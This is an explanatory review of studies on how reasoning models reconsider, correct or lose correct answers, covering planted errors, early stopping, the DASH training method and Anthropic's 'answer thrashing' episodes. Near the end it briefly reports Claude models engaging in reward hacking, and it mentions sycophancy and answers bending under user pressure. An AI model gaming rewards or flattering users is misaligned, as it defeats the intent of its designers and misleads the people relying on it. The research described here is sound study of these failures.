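For DeepSeek-R1, the only large reasoning model in the study, the main text reports a shift rate of no more than 0.25% on MATH-500, while an appendix reports around 5% on the same benchmark. Both figures seem too low, given that re-checking takes up much of the text in the R1 traces that Marjanović and colleagues read. One reason may be that the judging program cut every trace to 4,096 characters, well under a thousand words, and much of R1's reconsidering comes after that point.

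R1 also got only about half of the problems right, while *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy above 95% for the best models on the same benchmark. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens and the grading required an exact match, so R1 was probably working under conditions that don't suit it. A tight limit also lowers accuracy especially in responses with shifts, since a model that starts again halfway may run out of tokens.

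### Telling a model to reconsider

In the same study, forcing the model to reconsider did help. After the model answered each problem, the researchers queried it again with an added sentence: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in mathematics rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers but replaced 23,500 correct answers with wrong ones.

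Two repairs for every spoiled answer sounds like a model that can tell its bad answers from its good ones. A formula from Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, helps to check this. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first pass, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the second pass repairs, and $d$ the share of correct answers that it damages, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1 - a)\,r - a\,d$$

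Applying it to the counts that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro published gives the following rates:

| Model and task | First-pass accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.2% | 23% | 23% | +8.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 55.1% | 34% | 17% | +6.0 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 44.2% | 22% | 37% | −4.2 points |
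| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 9.7% | 7% | 62% | +0.5 points |

In mathematics, the small model was as likely to make a correct answer wrong as to fix a wrong one. It still gained correct answers overall because it started with twice as many wrong answers as correct ones. In crosswords, it lost most of its correct answers but ended with as many as before, again because wrong answers outnumbered correct ones at the start. Only Qwen2.5-7B fixed wrong answers at a clearly higher rate than it lost correct ones, and Llama 3.1-8B did the reverse.

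The gain in mathematics was 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of attempts and 5.8 points on the rest. This suggests that reconsidering is most useful when the model is unsure, but part of the difference arises because the uncertain attempts had more errors to correct. Their first-pass accuracy was 20%, compared with 36% for the rest.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the cue from the effect of a second attempt, because it compares a first pass with a cued second pass. At temperatures above 0, asking again without the cue would correct some wrong answers and make some right ones wrong.

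### Repairs that only fix the format

A second attempt can also raise the score without any better reasoning. A grading program has to find the answer in the model's text before it can mark it, so if the model ran out of tokens or left out the required marker, the program marks the answer wrong. When the model then gets another turn and finishes properly, the score goes up, just as it would if the model had corrected a mistake in its reasoning.

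Chen and colleagues measured how much of the apparent self-correction is of this kind. They told models to review their answers and split the change in accuracy into three parts:

$$\Delta_{\text{total}} = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{recovered}} + \Delta_{\text{lost}}$$

The content part covers cases where the program could read the answers from both before and after the review, so the answer itself must have changed. The recovered part covers correct answers that became readable only after the review, and the lost part covers correct answers that became unreadable.

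Qwen3.5-9B seemed to gain 14.5 points from reviewing its answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but only 0.8 points of that gain came from content. With better prompts and longer token limits, Qwen3.5-2B's apparent loss of 5.3 points on the same test became a gain of 8.0.

The neatest demonstration used Qwen3.5-4B on school word problems. Chen and colleagues took the model's initial responses that the program couldn't read and added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to the end. The model then completed the sentence correctly 63.5% of the time. Two full rounds of review had produced a correct answer in 19.2% of these cases.

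Formatting doesn't explain all of the improvement. To test the split between format and content, Chen and colleagues left the models' reasoning unchanged and forced a readable final answer by allowing only valid answer tokens. In cases with many unreadable answers, this typically removed 71% of the difference between the total effect and the content part. But the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models still gained about 5 points on MMLU, which could reflect real corrections or a side effect of the forcing. Both models also made small but real improvements on TriviaQA, a quiz with short free-text answers.

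The smallest models (0.8 and 2 billion parameters) changed their readable answers in up to 20% of cases, usually for the worse. On the same tasks, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models changed theirs in at most 3% of cases.

These results come from models that were told to revise, mostly with their thinking mode off, so we can't infer much from them about how often a spontaneous "wait" is justified. But they are a reason to doubt the gain of 8.41 points, because the mathematics prompt in that experiment had a tight token limit and a strict answer format, and format repair is common under those conditions. Some of the 50,574 repaired answers may have been right from the start but unreadable, and we can't tell how many from the published totals.

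### Planting a mistake

A cleaner way to find out whether a model notices errors is to put one there. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, wrote known errors into the text of 14 models that were answering without a reasoning trace (four of them Qwen3 models with thinking switched off), as though the model itself had made them, and let the model continue. In a second condition, the same error appeared in the user's message. Comparing the two gives what Tsui calls the self-correction blind spot:

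$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

A value of 0% means that the model handles both equally well, and 100% means that it never recovers from an error in its own text. The average was 64.5%, so these models usually failed to fix errors that looked like their own work, even though they were able to fix them.

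Adding the single word "Wait" after the error removed most of the blind spot:

| Planted error | In the model's text | In the user's message | In the model's text, plus "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a trivial question | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| Faulty step in a school word problem | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Real error from another model's solution | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The figures are the share of problems the models still answered correctly. Tsui typed the "Wait", so it was not a sign that the models had detected an error. The word itself makes the models more likely to re-examine their reasoning, presumably because re-examination follows it in the training data.

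Reasoning models write "Wait" without help, and had small or even negative blind spots. Qwen3-14B recovered from 12% of the planted errors with thinking switched off and 84% with it on. When the reasoning model QwQ-32B corrected an error in a word problem, its first word was "Wait" 73% of the time. Tsui traces the difference to training text. A typical example in collections of ordinary chat responses contains no correction words, while the medians in two large collections written by reasoning models are 30 and 170.

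So reasoning models do announce mistakes when there are mistakes to announce. But Tsui's main experiments can't show how often models raise false alarms, because they always contain an error. Even a model that catches most of its errors can raise many false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes an error in one step out of ten, and flags 90% of its errors and 10% of its correct steps. Half of its announcements would be false.

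Planted errors may also be unusually easy to catch. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models in a user's message. The models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

### Noticing is easier than recovering

Even when a model correctly announces a mistake, it may not reach the right answer, because it still has to recover from the mistake. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested identification and recovery separately. They prepared four kinds of bad reasoning: empty rambling, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question, and reasoning about the right question that reaches a wrong answer. In one test, they showed a passage to models distilled from R1 (smaller models trained on R1's output, here with 7 to 70 billion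 parameters) and asked whether it was useful. In the other, they inserted the passage into the model's own reasoning trace and let the model continue.

The models were good at recognizing the first three kinds of passage outside their own traces, and the larger models were better at it. When the same passages appeared in their own traces, accuracy fell for every kind. A model that could easily classify a passage about photosynthesis as irrelevant to a question about polynomials often kept reasoning about photosynthesis when the passage was in its trace. With short irrelevant passages, the larger models were worse at recovering than the smaller ones.

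The models handled wrong solutions poorly in both tests. They often failed to recognize them, and were much worse at judging a finished solution than at solving the problem themselves. Yang and colleagues had told them not to solve the problem while judging, which makes the task harder. When a wrong solution was in the trace, adding "But wait, let me think again" improved accuracy a lot, but it stayed far below what the models reached when they started from scratch.

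Yang and colleagues' results look worse than Tsui's for reasoning models, probably because the planted errors were different. Tsui planted an isolated slip or a faulty step, whereas Yang and colleagues planted a whole trace, which could end with a boxed answer and a remark that the calculation can be trusted. Early errors are hard to recover from even when they aren't planted. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* reports that when the first step of a trace is wrong, the final answer is likely to be wrong as well.

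### Most re-checking confirms the first answer

Outside such experiments, models seldom change an answer once they have written it down. Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models, including the May 2025 version of R1, on five mathematics benchmarks. They had another language model mark every place where a trace reaches a candidate answer, and human checkers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. They counted the text between one candidate and the next as a reflection.

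More than 90% of reflections ended on the answer they started from, whether it was right or wrong. Usually, less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a correct one. Depending on the model, the text after the first candidate answer used between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

Reflection may still be useful in training, mainly because it improves a model's first answers. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on traces cut off after the first candidate answer, and on traces that continued to the sixth, using the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longer traces scored about 4 points higher. Nearly all of that gain came from more accurate first answers, and only 0.3 points came from better corrections.

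### Nobody in these studies counted withdrawn announcements

None of these studies counts how often a model announces a mistake and then withdraws the announcement. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro give each trace a single yes or no, so a trace that drops an approach permanently gets the same label as one that drops it and later returns to it. Transient answer flips capture a return to an earlier forced answer, but this measure doesn't take the wording of the trace into account.

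The closest available data, from Kang and colleagues, give a rough upper limit on how often models leave a correct answer and then return to it. In the constructed 17 × 24 trace, the candidate answers are 408, 398 and 408. The method records one change from correct to wrong and one from wrong to correct, and it counts the second as corrective even though 408 was right from the start. Every return to an abandoned correct answer includes a wrong-to-correct change. Since those changes were mostly under 2% of reflections, such returns can't be more common than that, and some of the supposed corrections may only be withdrawn false alarms.

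The limit applies only if the model writes out a different answer between announcing a mistake and withdrawing the announcement, and often it won't. "Wait, I've made a serious mistake. No, the sum is fine" returns to the same candidate without stating another, so it is counted among the 90% of reflections that confirm, along with checks in which the model never announced a mistake. An announcement about an intermediate step can be missed in the same way. Withdrawn announcements could be very rare or quite common within that 90%, and counting answers can't show which.

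## When does more reasoning lose a correct answer?

A model sometimes reaches the correct answer during its reasoning but ends on a wrong one. This is an answer loss. The model may favour the correct answer for a while without writing it down, so researchers look for answer loss by making the model answer at intervals during its reasoning.

### Probing at every tenth of the trace

In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) made models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter at 10% intervals through each finished trace.

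In five open models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% with no reasoning to 49–73% with the full trace, depending on the model. But on 7% to 11% of these questions, the model was right before it reasoned and wrong at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test with up to ten options per question, this happened on 4% to 5% of questions.

Formatting, rather than a reversal, caused some losses of a correct answer. Qwen3-8B put its result in a LaTeX box in 27% of its traces, which biased the forced answer towards "A" and lowered its accuracy in the last tenth of the trace.

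A 2026 experiment applied the same procedure to Gemma 4-12b-it, an open model from Google. It also used the intermediate points, so a question counted as an answer loss if the model was right at any point in the trace but wrong at the end.

| | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 198 | 1,198 |
| Answer loss | 122 (12.2%) | 57 (28.8%) | 179 (14.9%) |
| "Normalised" loss | 37 (3.7%) | 15 (7.6%) | 52 (4.3%) |

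The last row counts only the answer losses that meet a stricter criterion. The overall rates aren't comparable to the much lower ones from Ballon and colleagues, whose count checks only the start and end of the trace. In the Gemma count, the model has many more chances to be right at least once.

The experimenter's explanation is a hypothesized state called "fragile correctness", in which the model favours the correct answer but further reasoning can move it away from that answer.

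### Was the model only guessing?

The more often a model's answer is checked, the more likely it is to be correct at least once by luck. A model that picked at random at each of nine checkpoints would hit the correct answer at least once 92% of the time with four letters to choose from, and 61% of the time with ten. These figures are too high for an actual model, because real forced answers are not independent draws, but a model that doesn't know the answer can still easily give it at some checkpoint and then change to another.

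The experimenter reran the questions on which Gemma had lost a correct answer, and Gemma lost it again in 46.8% of cases. It lost correct answers much less often on questions it had originally got right or had got wrong throughout. In about a quarter of the reruns, Gemma had given the lost answer a probability above 0.9, so that answer was less likely to have been a random guess.

The reruns started from the beginning of the question. A commenter in the online discussion pointed out that they may therefore measure the question's difficulty more than the model's state when it was right. The commenter proposed keeping the trace up to that checkpoint, removing the instruction to stop, and sampling several continuations. The experimenter agreed that this would add some evidence but doubted it would settle the matter. On a hard question, the model may pick the right letter by chance, and most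 continuations will then end wrong because the model can't solve the question.

A question's difficulty can explain a lot about whether an attempt is correct. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) used a measure of difficulty that ignored the trace to predict which of 192,000 DeepSeek-R1 attempts were correct. Given one correct and one incorrect attempt, this method rated the correct one more likely to be right about 87% of the time. Comparing reruns of different questions, as the Gemma experiment did, therefore can't distinguish the effect of a fragile state from that of a hard question.

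A decisive test needs questions that a model is unlikely to get right by guessing, such as problems with a free numeric answer. It also needs checkpoints chosen without regard to how the trace ended, and fresh continuations sampled from each one. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) meets only some of these requirements. It sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points in failed Qwen3-4B traces on the 2026 AIME. In the traces it shows, the success rate was high from the early points, then dropped sharply and stayed low. So a trace can pass a point after which the model rarely recovers, but a sample of only failed traces can't show how often that happens.

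### Continuing from a correct answer

Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, ran a test that meets all these conditions. They distinguish two probabilities at any step $t$ of a trace. The commitment, $\pi_t$, is the probability that an answer forced now is correct. The verdict, $\Phi_t$, is what Bachmann and colleagues call the potential, the chance of a correct final answer if the model continues. Stopping improves accuracy only if the commitment is higher, and the difference between the two is

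$$\pi_t - \Phi_t = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{s \ge t} b_s \,\Big|\, \mathcal{F}_t\Big]$$

where $b_s$ is the expected change in the commitment at step $s$, and $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything written up to step $t$. In words, stopping gains exactly what the remaining reasoning would on average destroy.

Many monitoring tools predict only whether a trace will end correctly, which isn't enough to decide when to stop. Two traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, even though the first trace's current answer has a 75% chance of being correct and the second's has a 25% chance. Stopping would raise the chance of a correct final answer for the first trace and lower it for the second.

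Zhou, Rong and Lin tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 on problems from MATH-500. In 379 traces, the forced answer was correct at some checkpoint within the first 2,048 tokens. They sampled four continuations from the first such checkpoint in each trace. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% interval: 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 checkpoints.

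Ten of 367 problems accounted for 40% of the losses when the model made eight fresh attempts at each. On five problems, it lost a correct answer in at least five of the eight attempts. This fits the Gemma reruns, in which the model often lost a correct answer again after losing it once on the same question. Fragile correctness does occur in the model tested here, but it is rare and mostly limited to particular problems.

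In the same paper, the researchers directly tested the effect of a false error announcement. At 90 points where the model held a correct answer, they inserted a sentence, written as if by the model, that admitted an earlier error and gave a specific wrong answer as the right one. When they forced the model to answer immediately, it was correct only 32.2% of the time and gave the inserted answer 64.4% of the time. But when they let it continue, 93.6% of the traces ended correctly, compared with 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

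The model recovered from almost all of these false announcements, and a program that stopped it right after one would usually have left it with the wrong answer. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compares a forced answer to that of a student who has to stop mid-calculation and copy down whatever is on the scratch pad. The recovery rate is much higher than in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who planted whole wrong solutions. Here, the correct working was still in the trace, and the model could return to it.

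### Losses outside mathematics

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, found higher rates on other tasks. They replayed the traces of five open models under ten early-stopping methods. When one method stopped at a correct answer, they counted how often methods that stopped later on the same trace gave a wrong one.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
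|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 0.8% | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.7% | 8.3% | 17.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 13.3% | 6.0% | 17.3% |
| HaluEval (factuality, two options) | 6.6% | 5.0% | 20.6% |

Guessing could account for much of the loss on HaluEval and GPQA-Diamond, whose questions have two and four options respectively. It can't explain the programming results, because a model is very unlikely to write a program that passes the tests by luck.

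Random variation in sampled answers can also look like the loss of a correct answer. To check, Nguyen and colleagues picked stopping points at random, sampled eight answers at each, and compared the results with a fitted statistical model in which accuracy never falls along a trace. The drops from earlier to later points were larger than this model predicted, but only by 1.2 percentage points on average. The largest excess was 3.6 points, for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

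### How much could a well-timed stop win back?

The Gemma experimenter trained linear probes on the model's activations to predict a loss, and stopped the trace when a probe predicted one. The best probe raised accuracy by at most 5.2% on the questions with an answer loss and 8.3% on those with a normalised loss. Questions with an answer loss made up only 14.9% of the total, so the 5.2% gain would add less than one percentage point to overall accuracy, before subtracting any harm from stopping too early on other questions. The probe that best predicted any change of answer was the worst guide to when to stop, because many changes are improvements.

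Better probes wouldn't gain much more on mathematics. Zhou, Rong and Lin calculated that a rule that used the right answers to stop every trace at its best checkpoint would gain 1.8 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Nguyen and colleagues report much larger gains for a similar ideal rule, from 54% to 73% for R1-Qwen3-8B on factuality tests. But that rule succeeds if the model is right at any one of a dozen reasoning lengths, so on questions with two options it will count many lucky guesses as successes.

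### Does accuracy fall as reasoning gets longer?

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, studied two models with 32 billion parameters, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and s1-32B. They tested both on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, fixing the length of reasoning at values from 500 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to end its reasoning early, they appended "Wait" to make it continue, and at the limit they forced an answer. They call a change from a correct answer to a wrong one between one length and the next a negative flip, and the reverse a positive flip.

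| Token budget | R1-32B accuracy | s1-32B accuracy | R1-32B positive flips | R1-32B negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 118 | 38 |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 87 | 52 |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 43 | 61 |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 24 | 79 |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 11 | 83 |

The paper concludes that reasoning becomes harmful on balance at about 7,000 tokens, where negative flips (right to wrong) begin to outnumber positive ones (wrong to right). But the accuracy columns contradict this, since both models kept improving until 12,000 tokens.

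The flip counts in each row also can't be the total of all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, as the paper describes them. If they were, R1-32B would have had 55 more negative flips than positive ones after 12,000 tokens, and would have lost nearly all of the 60 problems. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, or about half a problem.

As the number of reasoning tokens increased, accuracy rose substantially at first, then more slowly, and finally fell slightly. On GPQA-Diamond, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000. On MATH-500, accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens for the easiest problems and around 8,000 for the hardest.

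The inserted "Wait" might have caused the decline, so Zhou, Ling and colleagues also looked at 312 responses that had run past 8,000 tokens without it. Again, the longer responses were less accurate. This comparison has a different flaw, because a model usually finishes easy problems sooner, leaving only hard ones among the longest responses.

Zhou, Rong and Lin separate these effects. Let $A(T)$ be 1 if the answer forced at length $T$ is correct and 0 if not, let $\tau$ be the length at which the trace ends, and let $M(T)$ be the accuracy among traces still running at $T$. For a later length $T'$,

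$$M(T') - M(T) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T') - A(T) \mid \tau \ge T']}_{\text{change within the same traces}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T'] - \mathbb{E}[A(T) \mid \tau \ge T]}_{\text{change in which traces remain}}$$

Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's running traces fell by 8.3 points. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the average lost 16.8 points because traces that were already correct stopped and were no longer counted. The researchers found the same pattern in five other models. A drop in accuracy as natural length increases is therefore not evidence that the model is abandoning correct answers.

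Commercial models also sometimes do worse with more reasoning. Anthropic lets developers choose how much effort Claude puts into thinking, and more effort usually raises scores. But according to its system card, Opus 4.8 had a lower pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, at maximum effort than at the setting just below it. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 both show the same drop on the coding test FrontierCode in the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, Mythos 5 did worse at high effort than at medium.

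These results compare separate runs, so they don't show that the model ever reached the correct answer in the runs that failed. Chance may also explain some of the differences. Bulut gave a small Gemma model four attempts at each problem at each of four token limits, and on 18 of 40 problems the success rate fell at least once as the limit rose. With only four attempts at each limit, many of those drops will be due to chance.

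### Do lost answers come with a visible change of mind?

Zhou, Ling and colleagues read 80 randomly chosen negative flips, in which a correct answer became wrong. In 54 of them (67.5%), the model explicitly reconsidered the correct answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then wrote that it might have overcounted and changed the total to 198. In 16 other flips, the model tried a second valid method and made a mistake, and in the remaining 10 the text became repetitive. Some of the 54 reconsiderations may have begun with a "Wait" that the researchers inserted.

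In the hand-read sample, this figure measured how often the model openly rejected a correct answer. Later work cites it differently, reporting that in over 67% of cases, explicit reconsideration came before the model abandoned an approach.

Nguyen and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a smaller sample of 14 traces in which the forced answer went from correct to wrong and stayed wrong. The model visibly abandoned its earlier answer in only 4. The written answer stayed the same in 7, and 3 were unclear. Neither sample is large, but together they suggest that searching for "wait" would miss many lost correct answers.

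It would also flag many traces that never had a correct answer to lose. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that on the 2024 AIME, by one of its measures, the chance of a backtrack in the last stretch was 21% to 25% for wrong traces and 4% to 5% for correct ones. A model that is still backtracking near the end may never have solved the problem.

### Training a model to stop reconsidering

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, try to prevent answer loss during training. They start from GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1, in which the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Attempt $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is the reward relative to the rest of the group:

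$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. If the model calculates that 17 × 24 is 408 and then changes its answer to 398, training discourages the correct calculation as much as the mistaken revision.

The new method, DASH, cuts the trace wherever the model states an answer and compares each stated answer with the correct one. A token at position $t$ then gets the advantage

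$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A_i|\,\alpha_+\,d_j & \text{if its segment ends on a correct answer} \\ -|A_i|\,\alpha_-\,w(t) & \text{if its segment ends on a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

The factors $\alpha_+$ and $\alpha_-$ set the strength of reward and penalty. The weight $d_j$ shrinks each time the model reconfirms the same correct answer, so repeated checking earns little. The weight $w(t)$ grows from 1 to at most 3 over a wrong segment. Text before the first stated answer gets ordinary credit if the trace ends with the correct answer, a small positive credit if the model found the correct answer and then lost it, and no credit if the model never found it.

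In the constructed trace 408, 398, 408, DASH would penalize the step to 398, even though the final answer is right, and reward the return to 408. A false alarm such as "Wait, I've made a mistake. No, it is 408" contains no wrong answer, so DASH would not penalize it but would give it a reduced reward as another confirmation.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias related to response length.

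| Training method | Average accuracy | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.7% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 57.0% | 45.4% |
| GRPO + DASH | 57.5% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO + DASH | 59.5% | 47.5% |

The average gains are 0.5 and 1.3 points. The researchers claim the best accuracy on AIME 2025, the benchmark where models most often lost correct answers, but in their own results Dr. GRPO without DASH scores 2.8 points higher. The smaller average gain disappeared when they removed any one of four components from GRPO + DASH, leaving average accuracy below that of plain GRPO. Two larger models from other families gained more over GRPO, 1.5 and 4.1 points.

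DASH had a clearer effect on the text. Adding it to Dr. GRPO cut phrases that abandon an approach by 41%, from 1.80 to 1.07 per trace, while phrases that point out a contradiction became 13% more common. Average trace length did not change.

In the two problems that the paper uses to illustrate the benefit of DASH, the original model found the right answer several times but kept re-checking it and ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. It never settled on a wrong one. After training with DASH, the model checked its result briefly and answered.

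## Why does a model swing between two answers?

During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the model repeatedly worked out that the answer to a problem was 24 but kept writing 48, complained about it, and finally submitted 48. Anthropic calls such episodes answer thrashing. They are unusually well explained because Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during one of them. They are also very rare, and most of the wavering that users see probably has other causes.

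### Computing 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the safety and capability report that came with the model, reproduces parts of the trace. The problem asks for the area $S$ of a triangle, and the model reaches the equation

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$$

The model first writes that $S$ is 48. It then multiplies −12 by −2, gets 24, and confirms it, but gives 48 as its final answer. It says it keeps writing 48 by accident, apologizes, and writes 48 again. At one point it writes, "OK I think a demon has possessed me." Its response to the user derives $S = 24$ in one line and then puts 48 in the answer box. A model's calculation and submitted answer can also disagree when a user pressures it.

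Unlike the false alarm in the 17 × 24 trace, the error announcements here are correct. Every check shows that 48 is wrong, but the model still writes it again. In the published parts, 24 tends to appear right after the model multiplies explicitly or rejects 48. When the model states the answer afresh, it usually writes 48.

### How a wrong label can teach a wrong answer

The correct answer is 24, but training gave a higher reward for 48 because the problem's label, the stored answer that determines the reward, was wrong. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels.

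The GRPO formula shows how such a label could produce this odd mixture of good working and a bad answer. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at the triangle problem. All 16 work out that $S = 24$, and 15 of them answer 24, but one slips and answers 48. Under the wrong label, the slip earns a reward of 1 and the other attempts earn 0. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so the advantages are

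$$A_{48} = \frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.87 \qquad A_{24} = \frac{0 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx -0.26$$

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. Where all 16 attempts contain the same text, one advantage of 3.87 balances fifteen of −0.258, so the correct working stays about as likely as before. The attempts differ only in the number at the end, so the update makes 48 more likely there and 24 less likely.

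Anthropic may use a different algorithm, and real attempts never match word for word. But any method that scores only the final answer can change the answer without changing the correct working. If the same problem recurs in training, the model can learn to produce 48 when it recognizes the problem, without calculating anything.

Anthropic found signs of this inside the model. It used an attribution graph, which estimates which internal features contributed to a particular output token. A feature is a pattern of activation that tends to respond to one recognizable thing. The graph traced the written "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. For a token in the problem statement, it produced explanations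 like "Classic geometry problem recognition… the standard answer is 48."

Both results are consistent with the model having memorized an answer, but they come from a single transcript, and an activation oracle's description can be plausible but wrong. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the thrashing stopped, which would have been a more direct test.

### From memorized answers to memorized sequences

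In April 2026, Anthropic revised its explanation in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model also thrashed on variable names in code, so wrong labels were not always involved, and Anthropic now thinks memorized sequences in general can cause the behaviour. *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the card's examples, describes a case in which the model repeatedly produces "UseFieldNameByDefault" instead of the intended "UseDefaultIfEmpty". In another, it keeps writing 81.0 mW although its reasoning points to 405 or 810 mW.

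This explanation makes sense for a model that writes one token at a time. The sentence "I will now type 24" influences the next token but doesn't determine it, so the model can still write a strongly memorized continuation instead. It can react to the wrong token only after writing it.

Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of transcripts, and that it is about 70% less common in the training of Mythos Preview than in that of Opus 4.6. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. In most cases the model recovers and gives the user the correct output, so the trace that ends on 48 is atypical. Occasionally the model gives up and returns an empty answer, such as an empty list. Anthropic did not see thrashing in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect it to be common in real use of either model.

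### Panic without a verdict on feelings

Both system cards discuss thrashing in their chapters on model welfare because the text reads like distress. In Opus 4.6, a feature that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during thrashing. But it was also active in many other long traces that expressed no distress, and in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes overall. That is many times the rate of thrashing, so the feature is a poor sign of it.

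Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 episodes. Patterns linked to words like "stubborn" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it switched between answers, and fell when it recovered. Patterns linked to "calm" and "content" did the opposite. Because the change coincides with the first wrong answer, it looks more like a response to the failure than its cause, though it might still help prolong the episode.

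Anthropic says it is uncertain whether ideas like wellbeing apply to Claude at all, and it does not conclude that the model feels anything. But it suggests that such internal states may contribute to bad behaviour, since some of them rose before the model engaged in reward hacking, or getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

### The emoji that doesn't exist

In 2025, users found that asking for a seahorse emoji, which doesn't exist, could send ChatGPT and other chat models into a similar spiral. In its visible answer, the model would typically write that it was about to give the emoji, produce a horse, a dragon or a fish, write that this was the wrong one, and try again, sometimes for many lines.

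Futurism's *In Its Confusion* connected the behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to tell people what they want to hear. That might explain why the model agrees to the request, but it doesn't explain why it then writes a dragon. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces a more technical explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang. Before a model writes a token, it builds up a vector $h$, a long list of numbers that represents what should come next. The output layer compares $h$ with a stored vector $u_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

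$$P(v) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_v}}{\sum_{w} e^{h \cdot u_w}}$$

The more closely a token matches the vector a model builds, the higher that token's probability. For a seahorse emoji, the model builds a vector that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". If the emoji existed, this vector would match the right token or tokens. It doesn't exist, so nothing matches, but the probabilities still have to add up to 1, and the model outputs a neighbouring emoji instead. Once that emoji is in its input, the model can recognize that it is not a seahorse.

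The model also has to treat the emoji as real. *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes two possible reasons from an analysis by Theia Vogel: the model may have learned the mistake from training text, since many people believe the emoji exists, or it may generalize from the many other sea creatures that have emojis. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

In both the seahorse case and answer thrashing, the model aims at one output, produces another, and detects the mismatch only after writing it. In answer thrashing, the intended "24" is in the model's vocabulary but competes with a memorized "48", so another attempt can succeed, and usually one does. In the seahorse case, every attempt to produce the emoji fails because there is none. The model correctly identifies the emoji it wrote ("that's a dragon") but still believes a seahorse emoji exists.

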